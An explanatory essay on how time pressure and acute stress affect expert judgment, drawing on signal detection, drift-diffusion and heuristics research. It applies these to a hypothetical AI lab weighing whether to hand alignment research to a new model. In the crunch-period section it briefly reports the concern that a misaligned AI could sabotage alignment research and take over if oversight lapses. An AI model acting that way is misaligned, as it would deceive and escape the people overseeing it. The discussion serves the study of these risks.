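# How time pressure and acute stress affect expert judgment in high-stakes decisions

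## Time pressure, stress and what it means to judge well

Time pressure and acute stress can change how people gather information, weigh it and reach a decision. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with students in laboratories and less often with working experts such as doctors, pilots and fire commanders. People who must decide quickly, or under threat, tend to search less, attend to fewer things and decide sooner. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are in experts and when pressure does no harm. The answers matter for medicine, aviation and emergency response, and lately for artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of company leaders and researchers may have to judge within weeks whether a powerful new system is safe to rely on.

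### Deadlines, time pressure, workload and stress

People use "pressure" to mean several different things. A deadline is only the time by which a task must end. If a journal gives a referee six weeks for a paper that takes two days to assess, the referee has a deadline but no reason to hurry.

Time pressure is the felt need to decide sooner than the task requires. It depends on how the time available compares with the time required, so the length of a deadline is not enough to judge it by. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants searched the medical literature for answers to clinical questions, with limits of three, six or nine minutes. In earlier work such a search had taken 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 3.1 minutes. The researchers therefore expected the three-minute limit to create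 time pressure on 84% of questions, the six-minute limit on half of them and the nine-minute limit on 16%.

The same researchers draw on Ordóñez and Benson, who hold that a time constraint becomes time pressure only when it induces stress, so that the person feels a need to cope with the limit. This definition makes stress part of time pressure, but it is more useful to keep the two separate because either can occur without the other. A diner who orders in a hurry because the waiter is standing at the table feels time pressure, yet has no deadline, one easy choice to make and little or no bodily stress response. The feeling can also fail to match the time available, since some people hurry when they have time to spare and others run out of time without having noticed that they were short of it.

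Workload is the amount and difficulty of what a person has to do. An archivist with four hundred boxes to catalogue and no deadline has a heavy workload but no time pressure. If there is a deadline, the workload may well create time pressure, which is why *Psychological wellbeing in informal workers within the gig economy* treats the two as separate variables, with time pressure as a possible route by which workload affects wellbeing.

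Acute stress is the bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, lasting minutes to hours. It can occur without time pressure. A driver who has just skidded across an icy road and stopped unhurt still has a pounding heart, even though there is nothing left to decide.

Chronic stress lasts for months or years. According to *Chronic stress in relation to clinical burnout*, a review of other reviews, some researchers define it as prolonged exposure to stressors such as poverty, violence or extended caregiving, while others define it as a bodily stress response that stays active. Someone who has nursed a parent for five years may still be stressed on a quiet afternoon with nothing to do. Chronic stress differs from acute stress largely in how the body recovers. After a single scare, the body normally returns to its resting state. *A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection*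 describes how the response systems may stay active without adequate recovery when stressors are repeated, prolonged or uncontrollable.

Different fields define stress differently, which causes some confusion. *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* quotes the international ergonomics standard, in which "mental stress" means the outside influences on a person and "mental strain" means their immediate effect. An ergonomist may therefore use "strain" for what a psychologist calls "acute stress".

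A hospital emergency department on a bad night has all five at once. Researchers studying real workplaces can seldom tell which of them impaired judgment, so much of the evidence for their separate effects comes from laboratories.

### The fast and the slow bodily response

The body responds to a threat at two speeds. Within seconds, the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, raises heart rate and blood pressure, and the adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. Levels of noradrenaline and dopamine, two related chemicals that also act in the brain, rise as well. All three are catecholamines. Researchers often track this response by measuring alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that is an indirect marker but easy to collect.

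In the slower response, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which signals the outer layer of the adrenal glands to release the hormone cortisol. Cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins, according to *Stress and decision making* (Pabst, Brand and Wolf, 2013).

Their experiment shows this gap. They divided 40 healthy male students into three stress groups and a resting control group, with ten men in each. The stress groups took a decision task 5, 18 or 28 minutes after a laboratory stressor began. The five-minute group gave a saliva sample straight after the task. Their cortisol had not risen measurably, and their amylase showed only an upward trend. After the full stressor, which lasted about 18 minutes, cortisol was clearly higher in the stress groups than in the controls. The five-minute group had therefore made their decisions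 with, at most, the fast response under way.

The two responses may also affect thinking differently. Pabst and colleagues describe the effect of catecholamines on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning and self-control, as an inverted U, in which a moderate rise brings alertness and a large one impairs function. Cortisol has rapid effects that may shift the brain from effortful thought towards more intuitive behaviour. It also has delayed effects, which work through gene activity and which researchers suspect restore prefrontal function. Much of this is hypothesis, but it means that a stress effect measured at one minute may not hold at another. An official who votes five minutes after reading alarming news is in a different bodily state from one who votes half an hour after reading it.

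Not every unpleasant demand sets off the slow response. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, pooled 208 laboratory studies and found that the effect on cortisol varied widely between tasks. Cortisol rose when people were trying to do well on a task and either could not control the outcome or could be judged badly by others. Physical danger does not reliably cause a large rise. Stressors commonly raise the hormone five- to tenfold in animals, but people waiting for surgery show only modest increases, according to *Impact of stressors in a natural context on release of cortisol*. A tight time limit on a private task that the person can control will therefore probably produce time pressure without much cortisol, while having to defend a verdict in front of critics will probably produce cortisol even when there is plenty of time.

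### How laboratories produce stress

The best-known method is the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines an audience with a loss of control. *Fast and slow gene expression changes in blood following acute social stress* used a version in which each participant had three minutes to prepare a five-minute speech about themselves, as if at a job interview, before a panel of two. The panel kept neutral faces and took mock notes while a video camera stood in plain view. Anyone who fell silent for 15 seconds was told that there was still time left and that they should continue. Participants then spent five minutes on arithmetic they had not prepared for, counting backwards from 2322 in steps of 13 and starting again after every mistake.

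*Randomized controlled evaluation of the psychophysiological effects of social support stress management* reports that 70 to 80% of people show marked hormonal and cardiovascular responses to the stress procedure. A "stressed" group therefore usually includes some people who were hardly stressed, and they lower the average effect.

In the cold pressor test, the participant holds a hand in ice-cold water, usually for up to three minutes. The pain strongly activates the fast response. The cortisol response tends to be weaker than after the Trier test, so some laboratories add an observer and a camera to strengthen it.

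Threat of shock creates stress through anticipation, so few shocks are needed. The experimenter attaches an electrode to the participant's wrist or hand and explains that a shock may come at any time while, say, the screen is red, but never while it is blue. The method has two practical advantages. Participants can do a task during the threat instead of after it, and each does it under both threat and safety, so differences between people matter less.

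All three methods differ greatly from an expert's working conditions. The threat is to the participant's own comfort or dignity, it ends within the hour, and no one else suffers if the participant answers badly. In the study by Pabst and colleagues, the groups also differed in more than stress. The control group sat and read neutral magazines, which kept their fast response low as intended, while the stressed men talked and did calculations.

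### What an effect size measures

One experiment may score memory out of 30 and another may record seconds or euros. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation within the groups. The result is a standardised effect size, usually written *d*:

*d* = (average of the stressed group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

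Suppose that rested people get 20 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and stressed people get 18. Then *d* is −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person does worse than about 69% of the rested people, though the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but a small effect can matter a good deal where one wrong answer does great harm.

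When Pabst and colleagues compared how much amylase had risen since the start of the session, the stressed men differed from the controls by *d* = 1.64, which is very large. When they compared amylase levels in the same saliva samples at any single moment, every difference was below 0.61 and none was statistically significant. Levels of the enzyme vary so much between people that a real change is hard to see without each man's own starting point. The 1.64 figure is also imprecise because the control group had only ten men. A rough calculation puts the plausible range at about 0.8 to 2.4. Even a method that greatly changes a stress marker in saliva may change judgment only a little, or not at all.

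### Two ways in which a judgment can get worse

Suppose a reviewer examines 200 AI systems, 100 flawed and 100 sound, and flags those that seem flawed. A calm reviewer flags 84 of the flawed systems and mistakenly flags 16 of the sound ones.

Under pressure, the reviewer might find it harder to tell flawed systems from sound ones. This blurred reviewer flags 69 flawed systems and 31 sound ones. Alternatively, the reviewer might tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before calling a system flawed. This reluctant reviewer flags 69 flawed systems and only 7 sound ones.

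| Reviewer | Flawed systems flagged | Flawed systems missed | Sound systems flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 84 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Blurred | 69 | 31 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Reluctant | 69 | 31 | 7 | 2.0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s. Each system gives the reviewer some impression of how bad it is. Impressions of sound systems form one bell curve, and impressions of flawed systems form another, further along the same scale. Discrimination is how well a judge tells sound cases from flawed ones, and *d′* ("d-prime") measures it as the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The decision threshold is how much evidence a judge demands before calling a case flawed. It is a point on the scale, and the reviewer flags every system beyond it.

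To find *d′*, one converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve, written *z*, and subtracts:

*d′* = *z*(share of flawed systems flagged) − *z*(share of sound systems flagged)

For the calm reviewer, 84% corresponds to +1.0 and 16% to −1.0, so *d′* is 2.0. For the blurred reviewer the positions are +0.5 and −0.5, which gives 1.0. For the reluctant reviewer they are +0.5 and −1.5, and the result is 2.0 again. The reluctant reviewer has lost no discrimination whatever; only the line has moved. (The notation is unfortunate. Plain *d* compares two groups of people, while *d′* compares two kinds of case as one judge perceives them.)

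The blurred reviewer and the reluctant reviewer both miss 31 flawed systems, so a researcher who counted only missed flaws would report the same harm in both and would not know how to correct it. If the reluctant reviewer agrees to flag on less evidence, they again catch 84 flawed systems and flag 16 sound ones. If the blurred reviewer lowers the threshold far enough to catch 84 flawed systems, they also flag about 50 sound ones, half of the total. Instructions can change a reviewer's threshold, but restoring lost discrimination requires something else, such as more time or better evidence.

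Thresholds can also move the other way. An alarmed reviewer who discriminates as well as before might flag 93 flawed systems and 31 sound ones, and *d′* would still be 2.0. Whether this reviewer does worse than the calm one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, the calm reviewer does better, with 32 errors to the alarmed reviewer's 38. If a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the calm reviewer's errors add up to 176 units of harm, the alarmed reviewer's to 101 and the reluctant reviewer's to 317. Judging well therefore requires both discriminating well and setting a threshold that suits the stakes, and pressure could impair either one without affecting the other.

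The arithmetic assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, and it requires knowing which systems really were flawed. Experimenters can arrange for both. Outside the laboratory, people may find out late, or never, which systems were flawed.

### The crunch period and alignment evidence

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Some people who work on it expect much of the important work to fall in a short period near the end. In a 2021 post, *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Eli Tyre used "final crunch time" to mean the last few months to few years before the problem has to be solved, and "crunch time" to mean the whole century. Tyre expected that researchers would by then have powerful systems to experiment on, and that new AI tools might arrive every month or faster. Tyre also expected the stakes to weigh on people's minds.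 Some might deceive themselves about the situation, others might become frantic or depressed, and many would be tempted to work so many hours that the extra work did harm. Tyre labelled the post as brainstorming, and these predictions about people are guesses with no data behind them.

Ajeya Cotra, who had led grantmaking in technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the idea more specifically in an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The period she describes begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at a leading company. After that, progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. She proposes redirecting as much AI labour as possible from building stronger systems to protecting against them, including through alignment research. She reads the public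 safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as already giving AI a growing role in keeping later AI safe.

Cotra acknowledges that the plan needs a window of at least six months or so, and that it fails if systems become extremely capable within days or weeks. It also fails if the early systems are good only at AI research. She told 80,000 Hours that twelve months is "just not enough time" to get everything in order, and she hopes that developers would pause at the brink.

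Writers differ slightly on when crunch time falls. *Slowing AI*, for instance, places it shortly before developers deploy critical models. Their accounts share the features that matter for judgment. Here, "crunch period" means the months in which AI speeds up AI research, alignment work becomes possible with AI help, and people have to make decisions about stronger systems. It is uncertain whether such a period will come or how long it would last. If it does come, people will have to make consequential decisions at a pace they did not choose.

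Those decisions will rest on alignment evidence, meaning test results, audits, studies of a model's internals and arguments that bear on whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. In a behavioural audit, testers put the model into situations where it could deceive, cheat or exceed its permissions, and record what it does. In a study of its internals, researchers search the network's numerical activity for signs of aims that its behaviour may not reveal. Neither method has a known error rate. No one has a large set of models known to be misaligned on which to measure a reviewer's *d′*, although researchers can plant flaws in test models and see who finds them. The system being studied may also distort the results, since Cotra points out that a misaligned system would have an incentive to do alignment research badly. She also sees a dilemma in how much of an AI's work people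 should check. If they check everything, they become the bottleneck, but if they stop before they have good grounds for trust, they may give the system the power to take over.

### Ten days to decide

A hypothetical lab in the middle of the crunch period has trained a model more capable than any it has used before. Its leaders have ten days to decide whether the model may run the lab's alignment research. The model would choose experiments, carry them out, interpret the results and report them. People would read the reports but repeat little of the work.

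The leaders have two main pieces of evidence. One team studied the model's internals for signs of hidden aims and found none. Another team audited its behaviour and found that it did what its developers intended in most tests. The auditors disagree about whether the exceptions are clumsy errors or signs of something worse.

Approving a flawed model could corrupt the research that the leaders would later rely on to judge its successors, while rejecting a sound one would deprive them of its help in months when help is scarce. Whether ten days amounts to time pressure depends on how long the auditors need to explain the odd cases. The deadline is comfortable if they need four days and far too short if they need six weeks, and at the outset nobody knows which. Ten days is also much longer than any single stress response, so acute stress would come and go several times before the vote, perhaps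 when a bad transcript arrives or when someone has to defend a view in front of the chief executive. The leaders have to decide how much weight to give the clean study against the mixed audit, and how much evidence of a flaw would be enough to reject the model.

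## How a shorter time changes the way people decide

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and they can produce it by changing the instructions. Zhang and Rowe (2014) note in *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* that people decide more slowly and accurately when an experimenter stresses accuracy than when the experimenter stresses speed. How much accuracy people lose when they have less time depends on the quality of the evidence, and a model of simple choices specifies exactly how.

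### How evidence builds up to a decision

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two answers, such as "flawed" and "sound". In the model, the person keeps a running tally of the evidence. Each new piece moves the tally up or down, and the person answers as soon as the tally reaches the boundary for either answer.

The boundary separation, *a*, is the distance between the two boundaries. The evidence strength, *v*, is the average speed at which the tally moves towards the correct answer. The noise, *s*, is the amount of random jitter in the tally. If it starts midway between the boundaries, then

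accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × (1 − exp(−*av*/*s*²)) ÷ (1 + exp(−*av*/*s*²))

The first formula means that the odds of a correct answer are exp(*av*/*s*²) to 1, so they rise steeply as the boundaries move apart. The second gives the average time as the tally's average net distance divided by its speed, *v*. The tally travels *a*/2 in the right direction when the person is correct and *a*/2 in the wrong direction otherwise, so the average net distance is *a*/2 times the difference between accuracy and error rate.

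With *s* = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Evidence | Boundary separation | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*v* = 1) | 4 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Strong (*v* = 1) | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weak (*v* = 0.25) | 4 | 73% | 3.70 |
| Weak (*v* = 0.25) | 2 | 62% | 0.98 |
| None (*v* = 0) | 4 | 50% | 4.00 |
| None (*v* = 0) | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |

Halving the separation lowers accuracy by ten or eleven percentage points whether the evidence is strong or weak, but it saves much more time when the evidence is weak (2.72 units against 1.17). Extra time therefore improves accuracy less when the evidence is weak, by about four points per unit instead of nine. To reach 98% accuracy with the weak evidence, the person would need a separation of 16 and about 31 units of time, sixteen times as long as with the strong evidence. Someone who hurries with strong evidence is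 also more accurate than someone who takes great care with weak evidence (88% against 73%), and needs only about a fifth of the time. A judge who is short of time may therefore gain more from a test that gives stronger evidence than from a later deadline.

The last two rows follow from a limiting case in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016). When the evidence favours neither answer, accuracy stays at 50% however far apart the boundaries are, but decision time grows with the square of their separation, so doubling the separation quadruples the time. Rereading a file after learning everything in it is much the same. If the lab leaders with ten days to decide spend the last four going over the same transcripts, the extra time doesn't help them, though it may if the auditors use it to run new tests.

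Slow verdicts can look worse than quick ones because murky cases take longer and are harder to judge correctly. With the boundaries at 4, the person takes 1.93 units over the clear cases and gets 98% right, then takes 3.70 over the murky ones and gets 73% right. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) uses "complementarity" for a related pattern, in which people reach their more usual answer faster, on average, than the other one. If a manager noticed that the slow verdicts were often wrong and told everyone to hurry, accuracy would fall on both the clear and the murky cases.

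Less caution is sometimes better, though. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) considers a person who faces one decision after another and wants to make as many correct ones per hour as possible. The rate is the accuracy divided by the sum of the decision time and the delay before the next case. If the delay is 1 unit and the evidence is strong, the person makes 0.34 correct decisions per unit of time at a separation of 4, 0.50 at a separation of 2 and 0.59 at a separation of 1. Below that the rate falls again, since the person is close to guessing. This measure suits someone sorting parcels, because a mistake wastes only the time spent on it, but it would be a poor guide for a surgeon because it ignores the harm a mistake can do.

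In signal detection terms, a person who narrows the boundaries discriminates less well between flawed and sound cases, even though they read each piece of evidence as well as before. If the two kinds of case are equally clear, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 88% corresponds to a fall in *d′* from about 4.2 to about 2.4. The boundary separation therefore differs from the decision threshold, because it sets how much evidence a judge wants before giving either answer. In the notation of *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a judge who leans towards one answer from the outset has a tally that starts nearer to that answer's boundary.

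The model had a long record of success with behavioural data before neurophysiologists found activity resembling accumulation in neurons that matter for sensory decisions, according to *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*. But researchers typically apply it to very fast choices between two answers, and *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* cites a task lasting several seconds as an exception. Zhang and Rowe write that newer studies had challenged the standard account, in which instructions move only the boundaries and practice changes only the rate of accumulation. The numbers above are best taken as a guide to direction and rough proportion. The model also ignores how people choose which evidence to look at, which matters in longer decisions.

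### Working faster, dropping information, changing the rule

Suppose a relief agency must choose one of four sites for a field hospital. Its planner has scored each site out of 100 on three attributes and weighted each attribute by importance.

| Site | Water (0.5) | Road access (0.3) | Space (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 90 | 30 | 55 | 65 |
| Stadium | 80 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
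| Market | 60 | 70 | 45 | 60 |
| Quarry | 20 | 10 | 60 | 25 |

Under the weighted-additive rule, the planner multiplies each of the twelve scores by its weight, adds up the results for each site and picks the site with the highest total, which is the stadium.

The other two rules are heuristics, which use only part of the available information. Under the lexicographic rule, the planner picks the site that scores best on the most important attribute, and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. The school has the best water score, so the planner picks it after checking four scores. Under elimination by aspects, the planner sets a minimum score, say 50, and removes every site that falls below it on the most important attribute, then on the next, until one is left. The quarry fails on water, and the school and the stadium fail on roads, which leaves the market after the planner has checked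 seven scores. The stadium has the highest total, but the planner removes it because its road score is ten points below the minimum.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) tested such rules in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, the technical report behind an influential 1988 article. They first simulated ten rules on a computer, using thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They broke each rule into steps, such as reading a score, comparing two scores or multiplying a score by a weight, and simulated time pressure by capping the number of steps. Full weighing took an average of 28 steps for the smallest problems and 400 for the largest.

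To score a rule, they took the weighted total of the option it picked and placed it on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the best option gets 1. In the hospital example, a random pick is worth 55 on average and the stadium 70, so the school scores 0.67 and the market 0.33. The simulation gave these averages for problems in which one option could be worse than another on every attribute:

| Rule | Very unequal weights, no limit | Very unequal weights, 50 steps | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps |
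|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Lexicographic | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The equal-weights rule is to add up each option's scores and ignore the weights. Full weighing, the best strategy when there is enough time, becomes the worst when time is very short. A person using it examines one option at a time, so when time runs out they have examined a few options thoroughly and others not at all. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure it is better to look quickly at every option than thoroughly at some. No heuristic did best in every situation. The right shortcut depends on whether one attribute matters much more than the rest, and a person in a hurry would have to notice whether it does.

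They then tested whether people do this. Sixteen students at Duke University each made 40 choices among sets of four gambles, with prizes of up to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen hid the probabilities and payoffs, and each box opened only while the student held the cursor on it, so the researchers could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Students had no time limit for half of the choices and 15 seconds for each of the others. In pilot studies, students had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. In a second experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds.

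| Measure | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, the students mainly worked faster. They also spent slightly more of their time on the likeliest outcome, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they kept comparing the gambles in the same way. With 15 seconds, they worked faster still, focused more clearly on the important information and began to change their decision rule. They more often looked at the same outcome across different gambles, as in the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects, instead of working through one gamble at a time.

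Payne and colleagues inferred that people under time pressure first work faster, then drop less important information, and change their decision rule only when neither is enough. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared two small groups, each with one time limit, and did not observe anyone going through all three stages as time grew shorter. The change in the order of search was small and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059), although a second sign of a new rule, more uneven attention to the outcomes, was significant. Their tests also treated about 640 separate choices, rather than the sixteen students, as the units of analysis, which makes the results look stronger than they are.

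In the first half of the session, the 15-second limit cut the students' accuracy score from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it. About twenty choices had been enough for them to learn to decide in 15 seconds. Time pressure therefore probably does the most harm to people who are new to it, or who have never made that kind of decision at that speed. However, the students were repeating one kind of problem with every number on the screen, and few experts can rehearse a rare decision this way.

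People do not always adapt well. Zakay and Wooler, cited by Payne and colleagues, found that people chose the option with the highest weighted value less often under time pressure. In *When time is money*, each moment of delay cost participants money. They mostly adapted, but they earned less when their goal was accuracy than when it was saving effort. Conscientious people may therefore stick with a thorough method for too long when delay is expensive.

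### When simple rules match or beat full weighing

Payne and colleagues scored every rule by how close it came to full weighing, so by definition no heuristic could beat full weighing. That standard is reasonable when the weights are known, as they were in the simulation. But an expert usually has to learn from past cases how much each cue matters, and may learn it wrongly.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) build their defence of heuristics on this point in *Homo Heuristicus*. They reject the idea that a heuristic always gives up some accuracy to save effort. Their main example is take-the-best, a lexicographic rule for cues with yes-or-no values. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person compares them on cues such as whether each has a football team in the top division. The person checks the cues in order of validity (how often each has been right when two cities differed on it), decides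 by the first cue on which these two cities differ and ignores the rest.

The researchers compared the methods on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights, used 7.7. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best and tallying both predicted the other half more accurately. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each answer and gives them all equal weight.

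The explanation lies in a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains when a method's predictions are averaged over many samples of past cases. Variance is the error that comes from the method giving different answers when it learns from different samples. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with a year of London temperatures. When they fitted curves to samples of 30 days, more flexible curves always followed those days more closely, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days, because the flexible curves had also fitted chance variation in the sample. An expert who has seen 30 cases and tries to work out exact weights for eight cues, and how the cues interact, runs the same risk.

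Simple rules are therefore most likely to have an advantage when past cases are few and noisy. Take-the-best also does well when the cues largely repeat one another, because the later ones then add little. With yes-or-no cues, it gives the same answers as full weighing if each cue has at least as much weight as all the later ones together. The hospital's weights just meet that condition, since 0.5 equals 0.3 plus 0.2. But with scores out of 100, a site with a narrow lead on water can still lose to one with a wide lead on space, as the school does to the stadium. Tallying did well in early studies when the cues were correlated, there were no more than ten past cases per cue, and even the best weights explained half or less of the variation in outcomes.

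The advantage can also disappear. In one artificial setting with uncorrelated cues, take-the-best did worse than a variant that accounts for how the cues depend on one another. Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that more complex methods, including a neural network, outperformed it on the city problem once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities. Brighton replied that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best performed best at every sample size.

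Haste can still lead to bad decisions. The comparisons show that a good simple rule can beat a complicated one, but in those comparisons a computer worked out the order of the cues from cases with known answers. A person who relies on one cue because time is short may pick the most vivid cue, or the one that arrived first. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a different stopping rule for people who do not know which cues are valid: they keep looking until two cues point to the same answer. This works well if cues are easy to obtain. The leaders in the ten-day example cannot rank their clean study and their mixed audit, because neither method has a known error rate. The two also point in different directions, so under this rule the leaders would need a third piece of evidence before they could stop.

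## Narrowed attention and weaker working memory under stress

Acute stress may make people lose track of information even when they have plenty of time, unlike the students in Payne and colleagues' experiment, who dropped information because they had only 15 seconds. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person or animal uses, starting with those least central to the task. In this effect, called attentional narrowing, people attend mostly to cues that seem central or threatening. Easterbrook based the proposal on about 60 earlier studies, whose subjects included hungry rats and people copy-typing, rather than on new experiments.

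### When fewer cues help and when they harm

Suppose a person has ten cues, and only four bear on the decision. If arousal first shuts out the six irrelevant cues, performance improves. Any further narrowing shuts out cues the person needs, and performance falls. Hanoch and Vitouch (2004), in *When less is more*, note that researchers have widely used this argument to explain the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an inverted U that relates arousal to performance.

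A small calculation shows both halves of the prediction. Assume that each relevant cue separates flawed cases from sound ones by one standard deviation, that irrelevant cues add only noise, that the noise in different cues is independent and that the person gives equal weight to every cue they use. If they use *k* cues, of which *m* are relevant, their discrimination is

*d′* = *m* ÷ √*k*

| Cues still in use | *d′* if the relevant cues are the most central | *d′* if the relevant cues are the most peripheral |
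|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 7 | 1.51 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Narrowed attention improves performance at first only if the distractions are at the edge of attention. If the useful cues are there instead, narrowing harms performance from the start.

Narrowed attention can help an anaesthetist in one operation and delay the right treatment in another. When the heart monitor shows a lethal rhythm, the decisive cue is on the screen that everyone is already watching, so an anaesthetist who no longer notices the telephone or the conversation probably acts sooner. But when an allergic reaction makes the patient's blood pressure collapse and the clearest sign is a rash hidden under the surgical drapes, an anaesthetist who stares at the pressure reading may treat the low pressure for several minutes before anyone lifts the drapes.

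Two versions of the hypothesis differ on whether stressed people take in less overall. In Easterbrook's version, total capacity stays the same and arousal only changes how people distribute it, so they should do better on the central task as they do worse on the peripheral one. Loterre's *Easterbrook's cue-utilization hypothesis*, an entry in an online vocabulary of scientific terms, instead describes a reduction in how much a person can process at once. In that version, performance on the central task need not improve.

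### Dual tasks and weapons

Researchers can test for narrowing by giving people a central task and a peripheral task at the same time. In *Interaction of Arousal and Task Difficulty upon Perceptual Restriction*, participants worked on a central task while estimating how many black dots, from one to eight, surrounded it. Half did this with a hand in ice water. This stressed group did worse on the dots when the central task was fairly easy, as Easterbrook would predict, but better when it was extremely difficult, and the reversal was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). The researchers concluded that the range of cues people use depends on the difficulty of the material as well as on arousal.

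A "central" task can be at the edge of the visual field. In *Cognitive tunneling* (1983), high school volunteers did a main task at the edge of their vision, either alone or in front of an audience that was evaluating them. The results partly supported the idea that people under stress can attend to such a task without doing it any worse. Attention therefore seems to narrow to whatever a person takes to be the main task. This is encouraging if they have identified that task correctly, but it doesn't help the anaesthetist who mistakenly thinks the main task is to raise the blood pressure.

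The best-known example of narrowed attention outside the laboratory is weapon focus, in which a witness to an armed robbery looks at the gun and may later describe it well but the robber's face badly. *How Emotional Arousal Modulates Memory* (Sharot and Phelps, 2004) cites a 1987 study by Loftus, Loftus and Messo in which an emotional slide drew eye movements consistent with narrowing. Narrowed attention could improve memory for the central details of an event at the expense of the rest. However, a gun is also unusual in a shop, so where people look cannot alone show whether they are responding to the threat or to the surprise.

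Some direct tests have not supported Easterbrook's hypothesis that arousal narrows attention. In a master's thesis, *Easterbrook's hypothesis and eyewitness cue utilization*, Hill (1983) found no significant effect of arousal on errors in answering questions about an event. A single null result is weak evidence, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. In *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, Orehek (2009) wrote that researchers had come to accept the hypothesis almost as a law, and concluded from eight studies that it needed serious qualification. The evidence supports narrowing as a common tendency, but the effect is not dependable enough to predict what a particular stressed person will overlook.

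### Working memory, flexibility and inhibition

A judge must also hold the evidence in mind and work with it. This requires abilities that psychologists call executive functions and usually divide into three. Working memory keeps information in mind and updates it. In the *n*-back task, for example, a person hears a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking, as when a person sorting cards by colour has to start sorting them by shape. Inhibition includes response inhibition, which stops a person from acting out of habit, and cognitive inhibition, which keeps out distracting information.

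Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples, and negative values mean the stressed group did worse.

| Ability | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
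| Cognitive inhibition | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

The working memory result is the most secure because it comes from 34 studies, while the flexibility result comes from only six. In the working memory studies, the average stressed person did worse than about 58% of the unstressed group, compared with the 50% expected if stress had no effect.

On average, stress impaired cognitive inhibition, making people worse at ignoring distractions. This is hard to reconcile with Easterbrook's claim that arousal makes people drop irrelevant cues first, which should have made them better at it. Shields and colleagues suggest that stress draws attention to whatever is most striking, especially anything connected with the threat, whether or not it matters to the task. They also suggest that stress weakens control over thought while strengthening control over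 action, which would help someone fight or flee.

That second suggestion depends heavily on the gain in response inhibition, which may not be real. In a commentary with the same main title, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) objected to how Shields and colleagues had classified the tasks. Four studies used a test in which nine digits appear equally often and people press a key for every digit except one. Shields and colleagues had counted this test as cognitive inhibition, although it closely resembles tests they had counted as response inhibition. When Dang moved the four studies to response inhibition, the gain shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

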